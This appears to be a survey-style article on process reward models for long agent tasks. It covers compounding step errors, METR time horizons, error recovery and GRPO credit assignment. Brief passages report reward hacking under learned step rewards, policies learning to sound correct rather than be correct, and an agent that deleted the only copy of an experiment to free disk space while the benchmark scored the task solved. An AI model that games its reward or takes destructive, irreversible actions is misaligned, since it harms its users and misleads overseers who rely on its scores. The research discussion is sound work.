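# Intermediate reward modelling for open-ended agent tasks

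## What is an intermediate reward?

An intermediate reward is a score for one step of a long task rather than for the finished result. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. It has become a practical question because of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, sometimes hundreds. Developers usually train and judge these agents on the final result. Intermediate reward modelling is the attempt to build a second model that scores the individual steps.

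### Agents, steps and runs

Suppose a company asks an agent for a report on the German heat pump market, covering annual sales, sales growth, and the main suppliers. The agent searches the web for sales figures, opens a trade association's yearbook, and copies a table. It then runs code to calculate a growth rate, searches for the suppliers, and writes the report section by section. Around the twelfth step, it misreads a column and mistakes units shipped to wholesalers for units installed in homes. The growth rate and the forecast based on it are now wrong, though the report may still read very well.

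A *step* is one cycle of this work, in which the agent writes a thought (reasoning in plain text), takes an action such as a search, and reads the resulting observation. Only the action can change anything outside the model. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this interleaving of reasoning and acting as a way to prompt language models.

The whole sequence of steps on one task is a *run*, which papers also call a trajectory or rollout. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define a policy as a mapping from the history so far, meaning all past actions and observations, to a probability distribution over the next action. A language model fits the definition directly, since it takes the history in as text and generates each possible next action with some probability. Xi, Liao and colleagues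 (2025), in *AgentPRM*, accordingly write the probability of a run τ as a product over its steps:

π(τ | s₀) = π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here π is the policy, aₜ is the action at step t, and sₜ is the instruction together with everything that has happened up to that point. Training changes π but not how the environment responds to an action.

### Rewards, and models that supply them

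In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and each attempt earns a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more probable. This doesn't require demonstrations of the right behaviour, but it does require a source of reward. Some tasks have one built in, such as the score in an Atari game or the result of a game of Go, but others, such as writing a market report, do not.

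Leike and colleagues proposed filling the gap with a learned model, an approach they called *reward modelling*. People give feedback on what an agent did, and a reward model learns from it to predict their judgement. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores while people continue to give feedback. This approach assumes that a model can learn what people want accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. A manager who could never write the heat-pump report can often tell whether it is useful, but may not notice an error caused by a misread column.

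In this original plan, people judged outcomes, and the learning algorithm had to work out which actions had caused them, a problem known as *credit assignment*. When steps are scored individually, whoever scores them takes on part of this problem. Leike and colleagues thought it was usually impractical to give feedback on every interaction, and they pointed out that a person can only judge the value of single actions if they already know roughly how to do the task well.

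An *outcome reward* is one score for the result of a whole run. A *step reward*, also called an intermediate or process reward, is a score for a single step. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to produce step rewards. In a common form described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the PRM estimates the probability qₜ that step t is correct, given the task and the steps so far, and the reward is log qₜ. A step that the PRM rates as certainly correct gets 0, a step with a 50% chance of being correct gets about −0.7, and a step with a 1% chance gets about −4.6. The rewards of a run sum to the logarithm of the product of its step probabilities, so one very doubtful step is enough to make the total very low. The book warns that if the PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

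*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers two uses of step rewards. The first is as a training signal in reinforcement learning, where the score changes the policy. The second is to guide the agent while it works, without changing the policy. The agent proposes several candidate actions, the PRM scores them, and the agent takes the best one. Xi and colleagues use a broader version called beam search, which keeps several promising partial runs going at once. A cruder option is *best-of-N selection*, which produces N complete runs and keeps the one with the highest score. A wrong score can do more lasting damage in training, where the policy can learn a bad habit from it, than during a run, where it spoils one decision.

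### The comparison in mathematics

Mathematics was the natural place to try intermediate rewards, because a person can mark each line of a solution right or wrong. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers, so a program can check them exactly.

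One copy of a 70-billion-parameter model learned from final answers alone, by generating many solutions and training on those that reached the right number. Another copy learned to imitate solutions that people had written out line by line, which counts as process feedback. At test time each copy produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The outcome-trained reward model had learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and the step-trained one had learned from annotators who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. People then read solutions that had reached the right answer and looked for errors in the reasoning.

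| Training of the model | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
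| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

When answers were chosen in the same way, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers, but they differed considerably in how often a right answer had bad reasoning behind it. In a problem about a man who keeps changing his face mask, for example, the answer-trained model reached the correct total of 12 using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". A reward for the final answer does not discourage this kind of faulty reasoning.

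The last row complicates the case for step labels, because the best figures in both columns came from a reward model trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that this model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Apparently, recognising a bad line was easier to learn than working out the answer independently. They caution that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. The reasoning-error figures are also noisy. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters must agree on an error and 31.7% if one is enough, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to be meaningful.

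About six months later, Lightman and colleagues made step rewards famous with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained a PRM on 800,000 human labels for single steps, this time on MATH, a much harder set of problems. For each test problem they generated 1,860 solutions and let a reward model pick one. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for an outcome-trained reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

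That comparison was not quite fair, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as much data, while the PRM's data was weighted towards convincing but wrong solutions. So they repeated the test with smaller reward models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so labelling a whole solution "wrong" adds little information, whereas a step label gives the error's location. They attribute the near-tie in the earlier study to scale, since in their view a little step feedback does about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and more step feedback does better.

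The experiment measured selection among finished solutions. It did not train a policy against the PRM's scores, so the 78.2% does not show how a policy would behave under such training. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, also left open how far the result would generalize beyond mathematics.

The next famous result showed that strong mathematical reasoning does not require step rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) retraces how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, including ideas it abandoned, such as PRMs. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct. They also reported that a learned step reward led to *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well without doing what the reward should measure. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the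 first model in the series, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format, and no learned reward model.

### What changes when a model acts

An agent's actions can change the world, and those changes can remain when it retries a task. If the heat-pump agent emails a supplier to ask for prices, it cannot unsend the message, and a second attempt starts with a supplier who has already heard from it. A wrong line in a mathematical solution does no harm, and trying again takes only computing time.

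The agent's environment also responds in ways that the agent neither controls nor fully sees. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives examples: web pages change between visits, requests time out, and a database query returns only some rows. An agent that goes back to step twelve to try something else may therefore face a different situation. Runs are also long. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, whereas a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem takes a few hundred tokens.

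It also becomes much less clear what counts as a "correct" step. A line of algebra either follows from the previous line or doesn't, but whether a search for German heat-pump sales was a good move depends largely on what it returns. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there, a necessary step that leads away from the goal. Conversely, clicking the wrong button may do almost no harm if the back button works. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents, includes a neutral label so that reasonable exploration does not count as error.

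The result may be no easier to check than the steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long agent tasks, defines a task as a desired end state plus a checkable criterion for having reached it. Fixing a software bug fits that definition well, but the market report fits it badly because many different reports would be good and there are many ways to produce each one. Here, an *open-ended task* means one with many acceptable paths, no exact automatic check of its steps, and often no such check of its result. *Reward Engine* (2026) counts drafting reports from mixed files and sorting support tickets among such tasks, and *RubricEM* (2026) describes research agents in the same terms.

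In mathematics, an outcome reward is easy to compute and nearly exact, which sets a high standard for a step reward. For the heat-pump report, somebody must judge the outcome as well as the steps, so both rewards are fallible. Uesato and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. By that rule, open-ended tasks call for step rewards. They also noted, however, that judging a process takes more understanding of the task than judging a result.

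*Dr.Credit* (2026) trains report-writing agents with scores for single research steps, which it derives from a rubric, a written list of what a good report should accomplish. It outperformed the open research agents in its comparison. Because it also rewards the final report, this result is evidence that step rewards help, but not that agents need them. *RubricEM* assigns credit to whole stages of the work, such as planning and writing. Its 8-billion-parameter agent had the highest average among the open models in its comparison on four research benchmarks.

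### The claim

The stronger view is the falsifiable claim that without learned step rewards, an agent cannot become reliable enough at each step to be nearly certain of completing long tasks. It starts from the observation that small errors compound over hundreds of steps, while a single verdict at the end reveals less about any one step as the number of steps grows. The claim is limited to learned rewards because some feedback on single steps doesn't require a trained model, such as the error message when the heat-pump agent's code crashes.

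## How reliable must each step be for a long task to succeed?

It takes one line of algebra to show how errors compound. Suppose every step carries the same risk of an error that spoils the result, and an error at one step does not change the risk at the next. Let p be the probability that a step contains no such error, which is the agent's *per-step reliability*. The agent gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through all n steps of a task with probability

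P = pⁿ

An agent with 99% per-step reliability has a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps, a 37% chance of getting through 100, and about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000.

To succeed with probability P over n steps, an agent needs a per-step reliability of p = P^(1/n). The highest error rate it can have at each step, e = 1 − p, is very nearly −ln(P)/n. When P is close to 100%, this is roughly the acceptable chance of failure divided by the number of steps. For a 1,000-step task that should succeed 99% of the time, the limit is 1% divided by 1,000, or about one fatal error per 100,000 steps.

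| Steps in the task | Affordable errors for 50% success | For 90% success | For 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Raising the success rate on a long task from 50% to 99% requires cutting the per-step error rate by a factor of about 69, regardless of the task's length.

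These numbers depend on what counts as a step. The same market report might take one agent 100 long steps and another 1,000 short ones, so two agents with 99.9% per-step reliability could have very different chances of success. Many steps also can't ruin the result. If the heat-pump agent opens three useless web pages, it only loses some time. If only 50 of 1,000 steps could ruin the result, a 99% target would allow one error in 5,000 of those steps. That is still demanding, but it is twenty times the error rate implied by the table.

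### The half-life of an agent

One can test the formula without counting steps by checking how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of METR's early results. In his model the agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need, just as a radioactive atom runs a constant risk of decay. This is the formula pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, T₅₀, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

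P = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

If an agent fails at a constant rate over time, a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work means a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is its half-life, and the lengths for any two success rates p and q have the ratio ln(p)/ln(q). The agent therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as the half-life, 90% of the time at about a seventh, and 99% of the time at about 1/69. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

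Ord also turned these ratios into waiting times. METR had found that the 50% length doubled every seven months, and at that pace the 99% length would reach any given value about four years after the 50% length does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. If that trend holds, the wait would be a little over two years.

Ord calls the evidence for the model suggestive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data he used, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those lengths is 0.25, while the model predicts 0.32. Ord found that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's curve, though he ran no formal comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier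 mistakes.

People seemed to do better than the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their own mistakes. Ord points out that the mix of strong and weak performers in the human data could also explain the result. The weak performers fail early, so the average success rate then falls more slowly even if each person's risk is constant.

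### If the risk falls as the task goes on

A slightly richer curve allows the risk to change with length. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines break and patients die, has the form

P = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the scale and κ sets the shape. When κ = 1, the risk is constant and the curve is Ord's. When κ is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and then declines. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in early 2026, and METR (2026) later tested it against several alternatives. For the leading models, the estimated κ was between about 0.6 and 0.9.

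If the risk of failure declines over the course of a task, an agent will succeed more often on very long tasks than it would under a constant risk, but it will achieve high reliability only on shorter tasks. This is because the data more or less fix the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time, so a curve with a declining risk must put more of the failures into short tasks.

| Shape of the curve | 99% length, as a share of the 50% length | Success at ten times the 50% length |
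|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 (constant risk) | 1/69 | 0.1% |
| κ = 0.9 | 1/110 | 0.4% |
| κ = 0.6 | 1/1,160 | 6.3% |

An agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes if its risk of failure stays constant, or about 37 seconds if κ is 0.6.

The data cannot settle which figure is closer. METR tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's standard one. The curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data lies, and diverge at the ends. Estimates at 99% reliability are also doubtful for all the curves. Fitting a Weibull curve to human results gives a shape parameter of about 0.37, which implausibly implies that skilled engineers who succeed half the time on 90-minute tasks are 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second.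 This probably reflects tasks that some people misunderstood or could not do at all, because the fit treats those failures the same as slips.

An agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes the length at which it had a 50% success rate, about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In six runs of each task, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a series of independent risks of equal size, all six runs should agree on only about 3% to 7% of these tasks, rather than about two thirds.

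Much of the failure in METR's data therefore comes from agents lacking an ability that a particular task needs, and random slips account for less of it than pⁿ suggests. An agent that doesn't know how trade associations count heat pumps, for example, will misread the same column on every attempt. This matters for the argument about step rewards because more care at every step would reduce slips but would not supply missing knowledge.

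### What METR's measurements can bear

METR defines an agent's *time horizon* as the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/11 of the 50% horizon, whereas it would be about 1/3 if the risk of failure were constant throughout a task.

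Part of that gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the standard curve flattens to fit those failures. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A 99% estimate would depend even more on a few failures on very easy tasks.

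The 50% figure is itself imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set of tasks is nearly exhausted, so it barely separates strong models from stronger ones. According to METR, the set held 228 tasks in January 2026. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. It also notes that, as of October 2026, METR had listed no horizons for several newer frontier models, so the twelve-hour figure describes a model that others have since overtaken.

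Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

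The larger doubt is whether these horizons apply to open-ended tasks at all. METR designed most of its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, reconstructed from other benchmark scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside the two companies. The benchmark estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, and the 26.7 hours are an extrapolation, but these two problems alone can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

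METR has begun to address this with its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

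### How much evidence would 99% take?

METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human completion times are harder to measure reliably. A broken task or a debatable choice of method would also affect the result more.

Behind this lies a piece of statistics known as the rule of three. Suppose an agent makes no fatal error in N independent trials. If its true error rate were e, it would produce such a clean record with probability (1 − e)ᴺ. Anyone who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below e needs this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

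N ≈ 3/e

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. Showing that its error rate is below one in 100,000 steps takes about 300,000 steps without an error, which is the same 300 runs if the task has 1,000 steps. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 runs, or 470,000 steps.

METR's suite is too small for this. If an agent passed all 228 tasks, the rule would put its failure rate below 1.3%, which is just short of establishing 99% reliability, even for a mixture of tasks that take from seconds to days. Repeating the tasks would add little, since an agent's attempts at the same task tend to end the same way.

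High reliability is even harder to verify for the heat-pump report, because someone has to judge whether each of the 300 reports is faultless. If reviewers miss half of the spoiled reports, 300 apparently perfect ones show only that fewer than 2% are spoiled. A developer could therefore have an agent that is 99% reliable at open-ended work and be unable to prove it, or could wrongly believe that an agent is that reliable. This limits claims of very high reliability with or without step rewards.

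### Errors that spread

The formula pⁿ also assumes that steps fail independently, and there is now good data against that assumption. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. The 1,851 runs of computer use in a terminal averaged 33 steps, the 565 software repair runs averaged 28, and the 102 biological data analysis runs averaged 10. Some runs reached 200 steps.

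They count a thought or action as an error only if the agent committed to it, it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Merely reading something does not count. A reasonable search that finds nothing is not an error, but misreading the column in the yearbook is one if the column's heading was visible and the agent went on to use the number.

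Steps did not fail independently, since a step was much more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. In the software runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. One mistake can cause several wrong steps, as when the heat-pump agent misread a column and then got the growth rate and forecast wrong. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify the mistakes as new or as consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

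Because most wrong steps occur in clusters, raising an agent's overall share of correct steps to the nth power overestimates how many runs contain a mistake. If the software rates hold throughout a run, about 4.8% of steps are wrong over the long term. If those errors were independent, a 28-step run would have a 25% chance of containing no mistakes. With clustering, the chance is that of never starting a cluster, which is 0.97²⁸, or 43%. For a 33-step terminal run, the chance is 17% with clustering and 2% with independent errors.

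### Errors that an agent repairs

Overall, 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake still solved the task. The share was 72% for software tasks and 19% for terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues caution that the results on recovery and the comparisons between domains rest on smaller samples, and call them "directional".

A simple model with two states, on course and off course, shows why recovery matters so much. A correct step should not automatically put a run back on course in this model, because it may not repair an earlier error. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the final step was labelled correct. The heat-pump agent, for example, can lay out its forecast sensibly, check the spelling and save the file without a further error, and the forecast is still wrong. If the model instead put a run off course after each wrong step and back on course after each correct one,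 the software rates would imply that a run is on course about 95% of the time and that nearly every run ends well.

So the states have to describe the condition of the whole run. A run is *sound* as long as it carries no unrepaired mistake, and *spoiled* once it carries one that nobody will put right. Let a be the chance that a step in a sound run starts a new mistake, and r the chance that the agent eventually repairs it. A step then spoils the run with probability

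f = a × (1 − r)

and the chance of completing n steps is about (1 − f)ⁿ. This is the original formula again, with the rate of unrepaired errors in place of the rate of errors.

For software work, a is 3.0%. Taking the 72% recovery rate as r gives f = 0.84%, or one spoiling step in about 120. For terminal work, a is 5.3% and r is 19%, which gives f = 4.3%, or one in 23. The corresponding half-lives are about 82 steps and 16 steps. Terminal agents started new mistakes 1.8 times as often as software agents but spoiled their runs five times as often per step, mostly because they recovered from a smaller share of their mistakes.

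These figures are rough. A run with three mistakes counts as recovered only if the agent overcame all three, so the recovery rate per run understates the repair rate per mistake. In the other direction, the model leaves out the roughly 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no identifiable first mistake. Terminal tasks may also have been harder, which would lower the success rate after a mistake for reasons unrelated to repair.

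The model is most useful for seeing what would have to change.

| Steps that start a mistake | Mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | 5% | practically 0% |
| 3% | 72% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 0.3% | 72% | 92% | 43% |
| 3% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 3% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 0.3% | 99% | 99.7% | 97% |

Making a tenth as many mistakes improves an agent's reliability as much as leaving a tenth as many unrepaired. The 1,000-step task with a 99% target allows only one unrepaired error per 100,000 steps. An agent that makes mistakes on 3% of its steps could meet that target if it repaired all but about one in 3,000 of them.

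People seem to rely heavily on correcting their mistakes. When METR tried a curve with a ceiling on reliability, it considered research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts when choosing that ceiling. At that rate, someone who did 1,000 trivial tasks in a row without correcting any mistakes would almost never get them all right. Yet people finish projects with many thousands of such steps, presumably because they notice and fix most of their mistakes.

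The agents studied by Rahman and colleagues often failed to notice their own mistakes. In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When nothing had visibly broken, the agent caught the mistake by itself in only about one run in seven. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases and recovered anyway. Rahman and colleagues attribute the recovery to the environment, where a failing test or an error message exposes the mistake and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it.

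This complicates the case for learned step rewards. The software agents recovered through feedback on single steps, as advocates of step rewards would expect, but that feedback came from tests and error messages, not a learned model. In the heat-pump report, no test fails when the agent misreads a column, so corrections would have to come from elsewhere. A learned judge could supply them, though the frontier models that Rahman and colleagues tried as judges found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and terminal runs. Another option is to take a vote among several attempts at each step. The limit on how often errors can go unrepaired is the same whatever the source of the repairs.

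Some mistakes can't be repaired. Rahman and colleagues also searched the runs for unsafe actions and found 65, of which 75% were irreversible. One agent, short of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. For a step like that, r is zero, so the agent has to get it right the first time.

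## How much can final results teach an agent about its steps?

An agent that gets one score at the end of a run still has to learn which of its steps were good. Reinforcement learning solves this credit assignment problem statistically, because over many runs helpful actions appear more often in successes than in failures. This can take a very large number of runs, and published theorems differ widely on how fast that number grows with task length.

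### One score for every step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, shows how this works. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and later used it to train R1. For each task, the agent produces a group of runs, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each run a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward R and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread:

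A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

If 12 of 16 runs succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful run then scores about +0.58 and each failed run about −1.73. Training makes every action in a run more or less probable according to that run's score.

GRPO uses the score A to estimate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average at that point in the run. The *value* of a point is the probability of final success if the agent continues from there with its current policy. True advantages differ from step to step, but GRPO applies the same estimate to the whole run. Zhang notes that a single wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. If the heat-pump report fails because of the column misread at step 12, GRPO also discourages the sensible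 searches before it.

Over many runs, the undeserved penalties tend to cancel out. A sensible search also appears in successful runs, where it earns a positive score, so its average score reflects whether it helped. But these averages are noisy, and small effects take many runs to detect. If a habit such as checking column headings raises the chance of success by δ, and about half of all runs succeed, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes roughly 2/δ² runs with the habit and as many without it. That is 200 runs of each kind for an improvement of ten percentage points, 20,000 for one point, and two million for a tenth of a point.

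### Near-perfect agents rarely get a useful signal

GRPO learns only from disagreement within a group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this exactly for rewards of 0 and 1. The update to the model equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the average successful run and the average failed one. With k successes among G runs, the standard deviation is

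σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

It is highest, at 0.5, when half the runs in the group succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail. The agent learns nothing from a group of the second kind, called a *silent group*. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a group of G runs is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with both outcomes | Runs per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 16 |
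| 90% | 81% | 20 |
| 99% | 15% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.16% | about 10,000 |

An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of its runs at a 1,000-step task takes about a million steps for each failure. GRPO then penalizes all 1,000 steps of the failed run, though perhaps only one caused the failure.

A rare failure carries a lot of weight. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as accuracy rises, the scores of successful runs shrink towards zero while those of the remaining failures become more negative. With one failure among 16 runs, the failed run scores −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. According to *ThinkPrior* (2026), the squared scores in a group with both successes and failures add up to the same total whatever the proportions, so a higher success rate mainly makes these useful groups rarer. But when only one run fails, its contrast with the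 successful runs depends on everything that happened in it, including accidents unrelated to the failure.

*Too Correct to Learn* (2026) calls this the vanishing-advantage problem, and several research teams have tried to fix it. A method called DAPO discards silent groups and samples new ones, which avoids empty updates, but at 99.9% success the agent must still produce about 1,000 runs for each useful group. Larger groups would also help. Bay and Yearick calculate the group size needed to give, on average, 95% of the update from an unlimited number of runs. It is 11 runs at a 50% success rate and 69 at a 95% success rate. Their approximate formula, which underestimates the required size when the success rate is near 0% or 100%, gives 2,500 runs at 99.9%.

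*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested a less compute-intensive method, adding artificial failures to groups in which every run had succeeded. This gave the successful runs positive scores again, but the scores were all the same, so they still didn't distinguish better runs from worse ones. Every version of this padding did worse than ordinary GRPO.

Harder tasks would produce more failures. If an agent had to complete 693 tasks in a row, each with a 99.9% chance of success, it would fail half the time, and nearly every group would be mixed. But the number of failures per step would stay about the same, and each failure would have 693 times as many steps that might have caused it.

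Open-ended work adds a further problem because the reward comes from a fallible judge. Suppose the judge catches every bad heat-pump report but wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. If 99.9% of the reports are good, about ten of every eleven rejected reports are good too. More groups would have differing rewards to learn from, but most of those differences would come from the judge's mistakes.

### How the trace of an early step fades

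Even when failures are frequent, later steps can obscure what an early step contributed. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) calculates how many outcomes it takes to tell a good early step from a bad one when each later step makes the difference harder to detect.

In the model, a run is in some underlying condition at each point, such as having read the sales table correctly or incorrectly. Two runs can be in the same condition even if their wording differs. Emadi compares a case where step t is correct with one where it contains an error, and everything after step t works the same way in both. The quantity Δ² measures how much the error changes the run's likely condition immediately after the step, and it is zero if the error makes no difference.

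The two cases then grow more alike, because a run in good condition and a run in bad condition can later reach the same condition. The *contraction coefficient* η is an upper limit on the share of the difference that survives one step. If η is 1, the step may preserve the whole difference, and if η is 0, the step erases the difference. For a run that switches between two conditions with probability q at each step, η = (1 − 2q)². A switching probability of 2.6% gives η ≈ 0.9.

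If the task has H steps, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² of the difference reaches the outcome. To tell the two cases apart with a total error of at most ε, counting both false alarms and misses, one needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

outcomes. This is Emadi's *signal decay bound*. Turned around, it gives a *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which n outcomes can still reveal whether a step was good:

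H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 steps if η is 0.7. More data helps little. At η = 0.9, a second million outcomes extends the horizon by only 6.6 steps, and judging the first step of a 1,000-step task would take more than 10⁴⁶ outcomes. But a million outcomes would be enough to judge that step if η were 0.989.

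How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on η, which Emadi does not estimate for any agent. The signal-decay experiments used artificial chains of ten states, with η fixed in advance. The measured differences matched the formula almost perfectly, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real agents behave like the chains. In one test, with η = 0.7 and 1,000 outcomes for each case, a simple classifier was right 89% of the time about steps just before the end. Its accuracy fell to chance at about 23 steps from the end, near the predicted limit of 26.

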